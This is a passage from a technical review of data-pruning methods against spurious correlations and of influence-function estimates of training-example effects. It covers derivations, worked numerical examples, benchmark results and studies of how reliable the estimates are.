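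*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a condition for when a shortcut dominates early training. The derivation assumes a very wide network in which the shortcut and the core feature contribute separately, with strengths βs and βc. If α is the share of bias-aligned examples, the core feature's contribution initially grows at the rate βc/2 and the shortcut's at βs(2α − 1)/2, so the shortcut grows faster when βs(2α − 1) > βc. This requires the shortcut to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, and more than five times as strong at α = 0.6.

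When this condition holds, for a period early in training the expected loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69) on bias-aligned examples and above it on bias-conflicting ones. A score based on early loss, such as EL2N, then mostly measures whether an example is aligned. In the glasses test, if having no glasses counts as a cue for "woman", the cue agrees with the label in 7,500 of 10,000 images. Glasses would then have to be twice as strong as the core feature to dominate, which may be why difficulty did not separate the men with glasses from the rest.

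Deleting the hardest examples can be a severe mistake on Waterbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images are bias-conflicting, and the hardest 20% is 959 images. If those 959 include all 240, deleting them leaves no example that contradicts the shortcut.

Fazla and Hashemi tested this deletion, with random removal as a control. They trained every model for about the same number of update steps and gave extra weight to the smaller class. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

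| Data set | Aligned and conflicting examples | All data | Hardest 20% deleted | Random 20% deleted | Easiest 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,555 and 240 | 81.2 | 28.6 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| Coloured digits | 52,551 and 257 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 55.5 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 1,500 and 300 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| UrbanCars-B (city and country cars on matching or swapped backgrounds) | 7,600 and 400 | 66.0 | 32.7 | 61.9 | 68.8 |

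Deleting the hardest examples worked worse than deleting random ones on all four data sets. The damage was smallest on MetaShift, which had the highest proportion of bias-conflicting examples.

Deleting the easiest fifth helped little, as the log-odds account would predict, because most of the aligned examples remained. Deleting the easiest 80% of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy to 89.6%, compared with 73.4% for random deletion. But keeping only the hardest 10% lowered accuracy to 35.2% on MetaShift and 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, well below the 66.0% and 51.1% for random subsets of the same size. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that a subset's bias depends heavily on the score, the selection rule and the subset's size.

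### Separating a hard bird from a misleading background

When the shortcut is strong, a waterbird can get a high difficulty score either because it is partly hidden or because it is on land. Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to separate these causes. They compare only examples that carry the shortcut associated with their class, such as waterbirds on water. The background helps all of these equally, so the remaining differences in difficulty mostly come from the bird. They then delete the hardest of these examples and keep all the bias-conflicting ones.

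This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 81.1% on MultiNLI. Mulchandani and Kim describe the results as state of the art, but in their table GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, reaches 77.7% on MultiNLI.

The Waterbirds and MultiNLI results required group labels for both training and validation, so the press release's claim that the technique works "even when you have no idea" which shortcut a model uses is true of the glasses test but not of these two. The results cover pruning rates of 25% to 75% on Waterbirds and 20% to 33% on MultiNLI, which are larger than the "small sliver" of data the press release mentions. On Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim also deleted examples to make the two classes equal in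 size.

Removing that many aligned examples weakens the shortcut no matter which ones are removed, so the Waterbirds gain does not show that difficulty was the right criterion. MultiNLI provides stronger evidence for using difficulty, because removing the easiest pairs that contain the shortcut did not improve worst-group accuracy.

Fazla and Hashemi estimate the two kinds of difficulty without group labels, using two networks:

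1. Train the first network for a tenth of the usual number of passes. After each pass, give every example the weight exp(−loss/median loss). An example with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, and one with twice the median gets 0.14. The network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy, which is usually the shortcut.
2. Freeze that network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second's outputs. If the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the combined loss is already small and the second has little left to learn from that example. If the first gives it 0.05, the second has to make up the difference from the core feature.
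3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for the two networks. The first average measures how hard the shortcut makes the example, and the second how hard its core feature is.
4. Split the examples into two clusters by their losses in the first network. Keep those with high losses, which are probably bias-conflicting, up to the chosen size of the subset.
5. Fill the remaining places with probably aligned examples. If the subset is at least 40% of the data, take those with the easiest core features, which deletes the hardest ones. If it is smaller, sample evenly across all levels of core difficulty, because easy examples alone would be too similar. For the coloured digits, always take the easiest.

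A Waterbirds model trained on 10% of the images, chosen this way, had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for a model trained on all of them. On the coloured digits, the figures were 83.4% and 56.6%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

The easiest way to judge whether core difficulty matters is to compare against a control that uses the true group labels to keep every bias-conflicting example and picks the aligned ones at random. With 60% of the data kept, Fazla and Hashemi's method scored 70.8% on the coloured digits, against 54.1% for the control. It also did better on MetaShift (79.4% against 75.2%) and UrbanCars-B (80.4% against 72.8%). This is good evidence that aligned examples with hard core features do extra harm, since the control had the advantage of group labels. But on Waterbirds the two methods tied at 83.5%, and with only 10% of the images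 kept, the control was slightly ahead, at 92.7%. Much of Mulchandani and Kim's gain on Waterbirds may therefore come from having fewer aligned examples, regardless of which ones they deleted.

The method depends on the first network learning the shortcut and little else. The derivation supports this assumption only when the shortcut is strong, and all four data sets had a common, known shortcut. It is unclear whether the method would find men with glasses.

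### Deleting different ends from different classes

Whether it is better to remove the hardest or the easiest examples can also differ between classes. *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* (Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) studied the detection of sexist text, using a training set of 1,269 sexist and 8,272 non-sexist examples. Some were counterfactuals, texts that annotators had edited slightly to change the label.

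They ranked examples by EL2N and by pointwise V-information (PVI), which measures how much the text helps a model predict the label. PVI is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct label when given the text, minus the same logarithm for a model given no text. If the correct label is "sexist" and its probability rises from 0.13 without the text to 0.80 with it, the PVI is about 2.6 bits. A negative PVI means the text lowers the probability of the correct label.

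Both measures describe how hard a training example is to learn. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call them "influence scores", but they are not influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a chosen test result.

The table shows macro-F1 scores for BERT trained on the data left after deleting 30% of each class by EL2N. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each class, then weights the two classes equally. EXIST, EDOS and HateCheck are test sets from other projects.

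| Examples deleted | Original test set | EXIST | EDOS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| Random | 63.6 | 36.6 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Easy from both classes | 52.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 | 28.0 |
| Hard from both classes | 76.6 | 52.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |
| Easy sexist, hard non-sexist | 78.2 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 50.7 |

Deleting hard examples from both classes improved all four scores, as did deleting easy sexist and hard non-sexist examples. Only the gains on EXIST and EDOS were statistically significant. RoBERTa also improved on EXIST, but its EDOS score barely changed, and its score on the original test set fell from 82.0 to 79.5 or 78.8, depending on which examples were deleted.

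Bandyopadhyay and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to shortcuts. They searched the training text for phrases associated with the sexist label, such as "women should" and "than men". Easy sexist examples often contained these phrases, and so did hard non-sexist examples, many of which were counterfactuals.

But those hard non-sexist examples are bias-conflicting. They contain the phrases without the sexist label, so deleting them should strengthen the shortcut. The gains probably have another cause, at least in part. The unpruned BERT scored 40.5 on EXIST, where a model that never predicts "sexist" would score about 34, so it was probably missing most of the sexist texts. Removing non-sexist examples that resemble sexist ones makes the classes easier to separate and could make the model predict "sexist" more often. That would raise the score on EXIST, where almost half the texts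 are sexist, without reducing reliance on the phrases. Testing on non-sexist texts that contain the phrases would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Which end to delete

In their conference slides, Mulchandani and Kim recommend deleting the hardest examples overall if nobody can tell which examples carry the shortcut, and deleting the hardest of those that carry it if somebody can. The first approach is safe only if the shortcut is weak, but someone without labels may be unable to identify a strong shortcut either. On Waterbirds, it would remove the examples the model most needs.

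Choosing whether to remove the hardest or the easiest examples therefore requires some idea of how strong the shortcut is, which is hard to estimate when the shortcut is unknown. A few dozen labelled examples can help. If most of the bias-conflicting ones have high EL2N scores, the shortcut is strong. When a data set has both a strong and a weak shortcut, there is no single right choice, since deleting hard examples to reduce the weak shortcut could strengthen the strong one.

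*Data Pruning* also cites a more general rule, to delete easy examples when data is abundant and hard ones when it is scarce. That rule concerns overall performance and does not account for shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Labels available | What to delete | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | None | The easiest examples overall, but not nearly all of them | Deleting the easiest 80% of Waterbirds gave 89.6%, against 73.4% at random |
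| Strong and common | None, but two networks can score shortcut and core difficulty separately | Aligned examples with the hardest core features, if at least 40% of the data will remain | Fazla and Hashemi beat a control with group labels on three of four data sets when keeping 60% |
| Strong and common | Group labels | The hardest examples among those that carry the shortcut | Mulchandani and Kim raised Waterbirds from 74.8% to 90.9% and MultiNLI from 65.9% to 75.9% |
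| Weak or rare | None | The hardest examples, in equal shares from each class | The glasses and dog-sled tests, without a random-removal baseline |
| Weak or rare | Labels for the shortcut | The hardest examples that carry the shortcut | Deleting 10% of the men with glasses worked, while deleting the easiest 97% did not |
| Unknown strength | A small test set in which the shortcut fails | Try each end on a small scale, alongside random removal | Deleting the hardest 20% of Waterbirds cut worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 28.6% |

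## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one example?

Influence pruning ranks training examples by their estimated effect on chosen test examples, rather than by how well a model fits them.

### The question that retraining would answer

Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of an example directly by removing it, training again, and comparing the test loss before and after. Measuring all n training examples this way takes n extra training runs. For the 206,175 MultiNLI pairs that Sagawa and colleagues trained on, this would take more than 23 years on one machine at one hour per run. Each run would also need repeats, because leave-one-out results are highly sensitive to the randomness of training, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*.

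*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a method from statistics that takes less computation than removing an example and retraining. The method calculates how the best parameters would move if the example's weight changed by a tiny amount. It can score every training example using a single trained model.

### Deriving the formula

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on an example z. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

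R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε. The quantity to minimise becomes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum shifts from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. Koh and Liang find the shift as follows:

1. The slope is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0. The gradient, ∇, is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter.
2. For a small shift, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of R. It gives the curvature, which is how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves.
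3. Since θ̂ was the original minimum, ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Ignoring the product of the two small quantities ε and Δ leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
4. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. The loss on a test example changes by its own gradient times this shift. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the test loss:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. The gradient on the right measures how the training example's loss responds to changes in the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions that the other training examples barely constrain. The test gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in the test loss.

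Removing z takes away its weight of 1/n, so ε is −1/n and the predicted change in test loss is −I/n. A positive score therefore marks a harmful example, since removing it should lower the test loss. The review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same rule, but *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses it, so a positive score there marks an example that supports the prediction. Deleting the top-ranked examples without checking the sign convention could remove the most helpful ones.

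### A worked example with five numbers

The simplest model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every value. If the loss on a value z is ½(z − θ)², the best θ is the mean of the training values. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the mean is 4.

The gradient for the value 10 is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. Adding weight to 10 therefore raises the mean at a rate of 6 per unit of weight. Removing 10 corresponds to a weight change of −1/5, so the influence function estimates that the mean will change by −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

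The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature from all five values, but removing 10 also removes a fifth of that curvature. Dividing −1.2 by the remaining four-fifths gives the correct −1.5. In a large data set, one example contributes so little curvature that this error hardly matters.

Removing several examples causes a larger error. The value 4 equals the mean, so its gradient and influence are both zero. The summed estimate for removing 4 and 10 together is therefore still −1.2, but the remaining values 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2, a real change of −2.0. Adding the exact leave-one-out effects would also fall short, giving −1.5, because removing 4 alone does not change the mean. Once 10 is removed, however, the mean is 2.5, so removing 4 as well lowers it further.

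A training example's effect on test loss depends on the test example. If the test value is 2, its gradient is 2. The influence of the training example 10 is then −(2 × −6) = 12, so it is harmful. If the test value is 9, the gradient is −5 and the influence is −30, so the same training example is helpful.

For the test value of 2, the formula predicts that removing 10 will lower the loss by 12/5, or 2.4. The actual reduction is 1.875, and it could not exceed 2 because the loss starts at 2 and cannot be negative. The formula overestimates the reduction because it extends the current slope in a straight line, while the loss flattens out as the mean approaches 2.

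### Choosing the test examples

The chosen test examples form the query set. To expose a shortcut, they should be bias-conflicting.

A model with a single weight on the shortcut, trained on the 100 images from the first section (95 aligned and 5 conflicting), shows why. The best-fitting model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on aligned images and 0.05 on conflicting ones. The gradient is −0.05 for an aligned image and +0.95 for a conflicting one, and the Hessian is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The table shows the resulting scores, averaged over each query set.

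| Query set | Score of an aligned training image | Score of a conflicting training image |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicting | +1.00 (harmful) | −19.0 (helpful) |
| Half conflicting | +0.47 (harmful) | −9.0 (helpful) |
| 5% conflicting, as in training | 0 | 0 |
| All aligned | −0.05 (helpful) | +1.00 (harmful) |

If every query image shares the shortcut, the influence function scores the five training images that conflict with it as harmful. Deleting them would leave no training images that contradict the shortcut. The calculation is correct for that query set, since relying on the shortcut lowers the loss on the query images.

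If the query set has the same mix of examples as the training data, every score is zero, because training has already brought the average gradient on that mix to zero and no small change in weights can reduce the loss. An ordinary test set drawn from the same source is therefore a poor query set. Its average gradient is close to zero, so the ranking depends largely on which examples happened to be sampled.

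*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested how the choice of query set affects the detection of biased labels in human preference data, where some labels favoured long or sycophantic answers. For length bias, it compared a query set of pairs whose better answer was concise, a set of pairs whose better answer was long, and the two combined. The concise set worked best, but the combined set still worked to some extent, so the query set need not be perfect. Less sycophantic queries were likewise better for finding sycophancy bias.

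In an early example, Koh and Liang trained a logistic model on hospital records to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would be readmitted. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten had been readmitted, but they removed 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving 3 readmissions among 4 children. Being a child now wrongly predicted readmission, and the model misclassified many children in the test set.

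The query was one of these test children, picked at random. The four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients in the ranking. The three who had been readmitted were harmful and the fourth was helpful. The problem was harder to see in the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. This was a favourable case for influence functions, however, since only four training examples carried the cue, whereas thousands of aligned images contribute to the shortcut on Waterbirds.

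### Choosing what to measure and how much to delete

The formula works for any output with a gradient, so the experimenter can replace the test loss with a more specific quantity. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses the strength of a chosen concept inside the network, represented by a direction in its internal activations. This can separate the concept from the wording of a particular query, but the experimenter must know the concept in advance.

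Sindlinger and colleagues take the difference between a training example's influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and its influence on an incorrect one, "The boy hurt herself". The effects of what the sentences share should largely cancel out. A similar comparison would suit Waterbirds, where the same bird can be pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

An example's estimated influence also depends on its loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p from the previous section, where p is the model's probability for the correct label, so hard examples count for more than easy ones. With conflicting queries, influence pruning therefore tends to pick aligned images that are hard to classify, the images that Mulchandani and Kim blame for the shortcut. Unlike EL2N, it can pick these without also picking the conflicting images, because their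 scores have the opposite sign.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this factor by using the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], as the loss. The goal was to find the documents from which a language model had learned a fact. The words that stated the fact had almost no gradient, because the trained model already predicted them with confidence. In one case, changing the loss moved the right document from 582nd of 1,000 to first. It is less clear whether to remove the factor when looking for harmful examples, because easy aligned images would then count about as much as hard ones, even if the hard ones do more to teach the shortcut.

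The experimenter must also decide how many examples to delete. In the model with one weight, deleting every example with a positive score would remove all 95 aligned images, and the model would then learn the shortcut in reverse from the five conflicting ones. Recalculating the scores during deletion does not prevent this if all the queries are conflicting. Aligned images still score +1 when only five of each kind remain, because reversing the shortcut would lower the loss on those queries even further. If only half the queries are conflicting, the scores reach zero when five of each kind remain. Conflicting queries are therefore suitable for ranking examples, but a balanced query set is safer for deciding when to stop deleting.

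### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, because step 3 sets ∇R(θ̂) to zero. People usually stop training a neural network before that point. Fitting the data almost perfectly causes a related problem. As p approaches 1 on every training image, the gradients and the curvature both shrink towards zero, and the score becomes a ratio of very small numbers. The Waterbirds model of Sagawa and colleagues may have fit its training data this closely.

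The Hessian must also have an inverse, which requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. Suppose two background cues, such as waves and a blue tint, always appear together in the training images. The loss then depends only on the sum of their weights, so it stays flat when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, and the Hessian has no inverse. Large networks have many such flat directions, and the loss may curve downwards in others.

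The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, an approximation that never curves downwards. Damping then adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the formula divides by 0.01 in a flat direction and by 1.01 in a direction with a curvature of 1. A pull in the flat direction therefore counts about 100 times as much as an equal pull in the other, and the choice of λ can affect the ranking.

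These changes also alter what the formula estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that the damped version estimates how the model would respond to an example's extra weight if it also had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. A pruning experiment instead retrains from the initial weights and may reach a quite different solution. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic model and correlated well with them for a small network, though they retrained the network from its existing parameters. Later studies found poor agreement for modern networks.

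Finally, the change must be small for the estimate to be accurate. In the model with one weight, deleting one aligned image lowers the loss on a conflicting query by 0.010, which matches the estimate. For deleting 90 of them, the estimated reduction is 0.90, but the loss actually falls by 2.30. The ranking stays the same here because all aligned images are identical. In a larger model, each deletion changes the curvature more in some directions than in others, so the ranking can change too. Koh and Liang left open how to handle large changes, such as removing a whole group of patients.

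### Approximations for large models

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would take about four terabytes to store at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid building it by calculating H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once for each query with an iterative method, then multiplying the result by the gradient of each training example. Each iteration takes about as much computation as a gradient, and thousands may be necessary. Later methods simplify the curvature further or leave it out.

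**Gradient similarity.** *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which doesn't use the Hessian. A training step on example z moves the parameters against z's gradient. If the test example's gradient points in the same direction as z's, the step lowers the test loss by about η∇L(z)·∇L(z_test), where η is the step size. TracIn adds up this product over copies of the model saved during training. A positive total means that z helped, so the total's sign must be reversed to match the convention used here.

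TracIn estimates how much each example contributed to the fall in loss during training, while leave-one-out retraining shows what would happen without that example. The difference matters when a data set contains near-copies. Removing one of two identical images may change nothing, because the model can learn the same thing from the other, but TracIn counts the contribution of both. This may help in finding a shortcut, since thousands of images of waterbirds on water have nearly the same background.

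Ignoring the curvature distorts the estimate. Koh and Liang tested this on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7 and every training 1 appeared harmful, because no pixel has a negative value. With the Hessian included, many of the harmful images were 7s.

**Projected gradients.** Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reduce a network to a much smaller logistic model:

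1. Replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained parameters. Each example's gradient then acts as its list of features.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it. The similarities between gradients stay roughly the same.
3. Apply a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the shortened gradients. Park and colleagues omit its correction for an example's own curvature, the one that turned −1.2 into −1.5, because it made little difference.
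4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data. This reduces the effect of the random seed and helps with redundant examples.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero and shrink the others.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses these steps mathematically, mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The straight-line approximation and the projection can both scramble the exact ranking, but very influential examples remain distinguishable from unimportant ones. That may be enough for pruning if a few examples stand out, but it is less reassuring if the cut-off falls among thousands of similar scores.

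*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a related method built for a model with 8 billion parameters and a training corpus of 160 billion tokens. TrackStar rescales each gradient so that a few parameters don't dominate, then reduces it to 65,536 numbers. After a curvature correction, it scales all gradients to the same length so that a score depends only on their directions.

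Two of these choices could matter for shortcuts. Scaling the gradients to equal length removes the factor 1 − p, so a hard aligned image no longer counts for more than an easy one. The curvature correction reduces the weight of whatever the queries share. Chang and colleagues wanted this because their queries shared a template. If the queries are all bias-conflicting, they may share the shortcut itself, and the correction would then reduce its weight.

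Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) keeps more of the Hessian's structure. It treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own smaller curvature table. It then assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, which splits that table into two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table has a trillion entries and the two small ones have a million each. Inverting the small tables is enough to invert their combination.

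EK-FAC keeps the main directions of curvature that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. In the example, this adds another million numbers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only to some of their layers. Calculating a gradient for every training passage still took too much computation, so for some queries a word-overlap search first picked 10,000 candidates. Such a search can miss influential passages that share no words with the query.

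### Self-influence

Self-influence measures how much a training example affects the model's loss on that same example. The score is ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), without the minus sign, and is never negative when the loss curves upwards in every direction. Dividing the score by n estimates how much the loss on the example would rise if the example were removed from training. Among the five numbers, 10 has a self-influence of 36 and 4 has a self-influence of zero. A high score means the other examples do little to help the model predict this one.

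Mislabelled examples often have high self-influence for this reason. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by self-influence. With TracIn, the top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels.

Bias-conflicting examples are also hard to predict from the rest of the data. In the model with one weight, a conflicting image has a self-influence of 19, compared with 0.05 for an aligned image. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses this score to look for bias-conflicting examples. Self-influence needs no query set, but it behaves like a difficulty score. Deleting the examples with the highest self-influence would remove the conflicting images, which influence-function pruning would keep if given the right queries.

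### Datamodels

A datamodel estimates the effect of each training example by retraining networks on different subsets of the data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained many networks on random subsets and recorded how strongly each network favoured the correct label of a chosen test image. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts this output from which training examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its estimated contribution to the output. A negative coefficient marks a harmful example, because including it makes the correct answer less likely.

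Fitting a datamodel requires no Hessian and no converged minimum, and averaging over many networks reduces the effect of random seeds. The coefficients describe an example's effect within subsets of the chosen size, often half the data, so they reflect larger changes than removing one example from the full set. Because a datamodel simply adds these coefficients, it cannot represent an effect that two examples have only in combination.

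The main drawback is the amount of computation required. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. At 17 seconds per network, this would take about 59 days on a single graphics processor. The same networks can be reused for every test image, but the method is impractical when one training run takes days. *DsDm* (2024) puts the minimum at thousands of trained models, whereas an influence function needs only one.

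## How reliable are influence estimates?

An influence score predicts how a model would change if it were retrained without a particular example. Researchers test these scores in four ways. They retrain without the example and compare the measured effect with the score. They retrain with a different random seed and check whether the same examples score high. They remove a group of examples, retrain, and compare the effect with the sum of the group's scores. They also check whether the highest-scoring examples contain the feature that the model's behaviour depends on.

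A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose 50 documents state the same fact. Removing one of them changes almost nothing, so an accurate leave-one-out score for each is close to zero, even though the model learned the fact from them. Similarly, each of the thousands of bias-aligned images in Waterbirds can have a score near zero, even though the model learns the shortcut from them as a group. Pruning deletes many examples at once, so the group test and the search for a known feature matter more for pruning than the accuracy of any single score.

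### Agreement with leave-one-out retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with retraining on networks of increasing size. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the existing weights, and recorded the change in loss on a test example. Their main measure was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the estimated and measured effects rank the training examples in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

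The first experiments used Iris, a set of 150 flowers, each described by four measurements. The networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so none of the error came from approximating it. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian needed damping to be invertible, and the correlation dropped to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

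The next table gives the Spearman correlations for image classifiers trained with weight decay. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. For each network, the experiments used the test image with the highest loss and one with a mid-range loss. The 40 training images with the highest estimated influence were removed one at a time.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
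|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removals, so its standard error is roughly 0.16. The differences between neighbouring rows could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the smallest and largest networks on MNIST is too wide for that. Weight decay did not always help. On ResNet18, the correlation for the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

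The estimates were also more accurate at the top of the ranking. For the small convolutional network, they matched retraining well on the 100 most influential images but much less well on images near the 30th percentile. They are therefore more reliable for choosing a few dozen examples to delete than for choosing a fifth of the data.

On ImageNet, the correlations between estimated and measured effects were below 0.15 for both test images Basu and colleagues tried. However, the measured effects were unreliable too. When they trained the model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Such a change could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

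Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation method might be at fault. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They also objected to the Spearman correlation because it ignores the size of the effects. In one example, two networks both scored about 0.85, although the estimates were close to the measured effects for one and far off for the other. Finally, they objected to continuing training from already trained weights. On MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during the extra training, which suggested that the model had left the minimum the formula describes.

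This reply weakens the claim that size alone causes the errors, but does not show that the estimates are accurate. Epifano and colleagues removed the training examples with the highest loss and retrained only the top layer, so they did not repeat the original experiment exactly. In their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network reached a significant correlation, and larger networks did poorly.

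Epifano and colleagues' objection to rank correlation matters little for choosing which samples to delete, since that requires only the right order, but it matters more for deciding how many to delete. Their doubt about continuing from trained weights is more serious, because a pruning experiment retrains from the initial weights. Basu and colleagues compared the two procedures and found similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for large models and data sets.

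Influence scores may also agree poorly with retraining because the formula estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. As Sindlinger and colleagues note, Bae, Ng and colleagues showed in 2022 that the usual repairs to the Hessian cause this mismatch, which was described earlier for damping. A low correlation with retraining may therefore come from the mismatch rather than from a miscalculated score. The mismatch is still a problem for pruning, because the retrained model does not have to stay close to the original.

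The most careful recent leave-one-out test averages out much of the noise that affected the ImageNet experiment. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a task with 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time and repeated each removal with 50 seeds. Including one full-data run per seed for comparison, this took 2,550 training runs. Averaging over 50 seeds reduces the random variation in a measured effect to about a seventh of its single-seed level.

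The LoRIF method compresses each example's gradient so that more of its detail fits in storage. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, against 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores projected gradients without this compression. The removals were random, so these figures do not benefit from the estimates being more accurate for top-ranked examples. But the data set was tiny, and in a larger one each example has a smaller effect that is harder to measure.

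### How the optimiser and learning rate change the estimates

Part of the remaining error comes from assuming the wrong optimiser. Some methods follow the whole course of training, instead of using only the final model, to estimate how a small change at one step would affect all the later steps. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step separately and carries momentum from earlier steps.

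In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared it with the usual one. They measured the true effect of an example by leaving it out of a single training step and repeating the rest of the run. If training passes over the data more than once, this is a smaller change than removing the example from the data. The table gives Spearman correlations for models trained with AdamW, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

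| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

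Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. The formula treats the effect of a change at each step as linear. The resulting error grows with step size and accumulates over the rest of the run, so examples that the model sees early tend to get the worst estimates.

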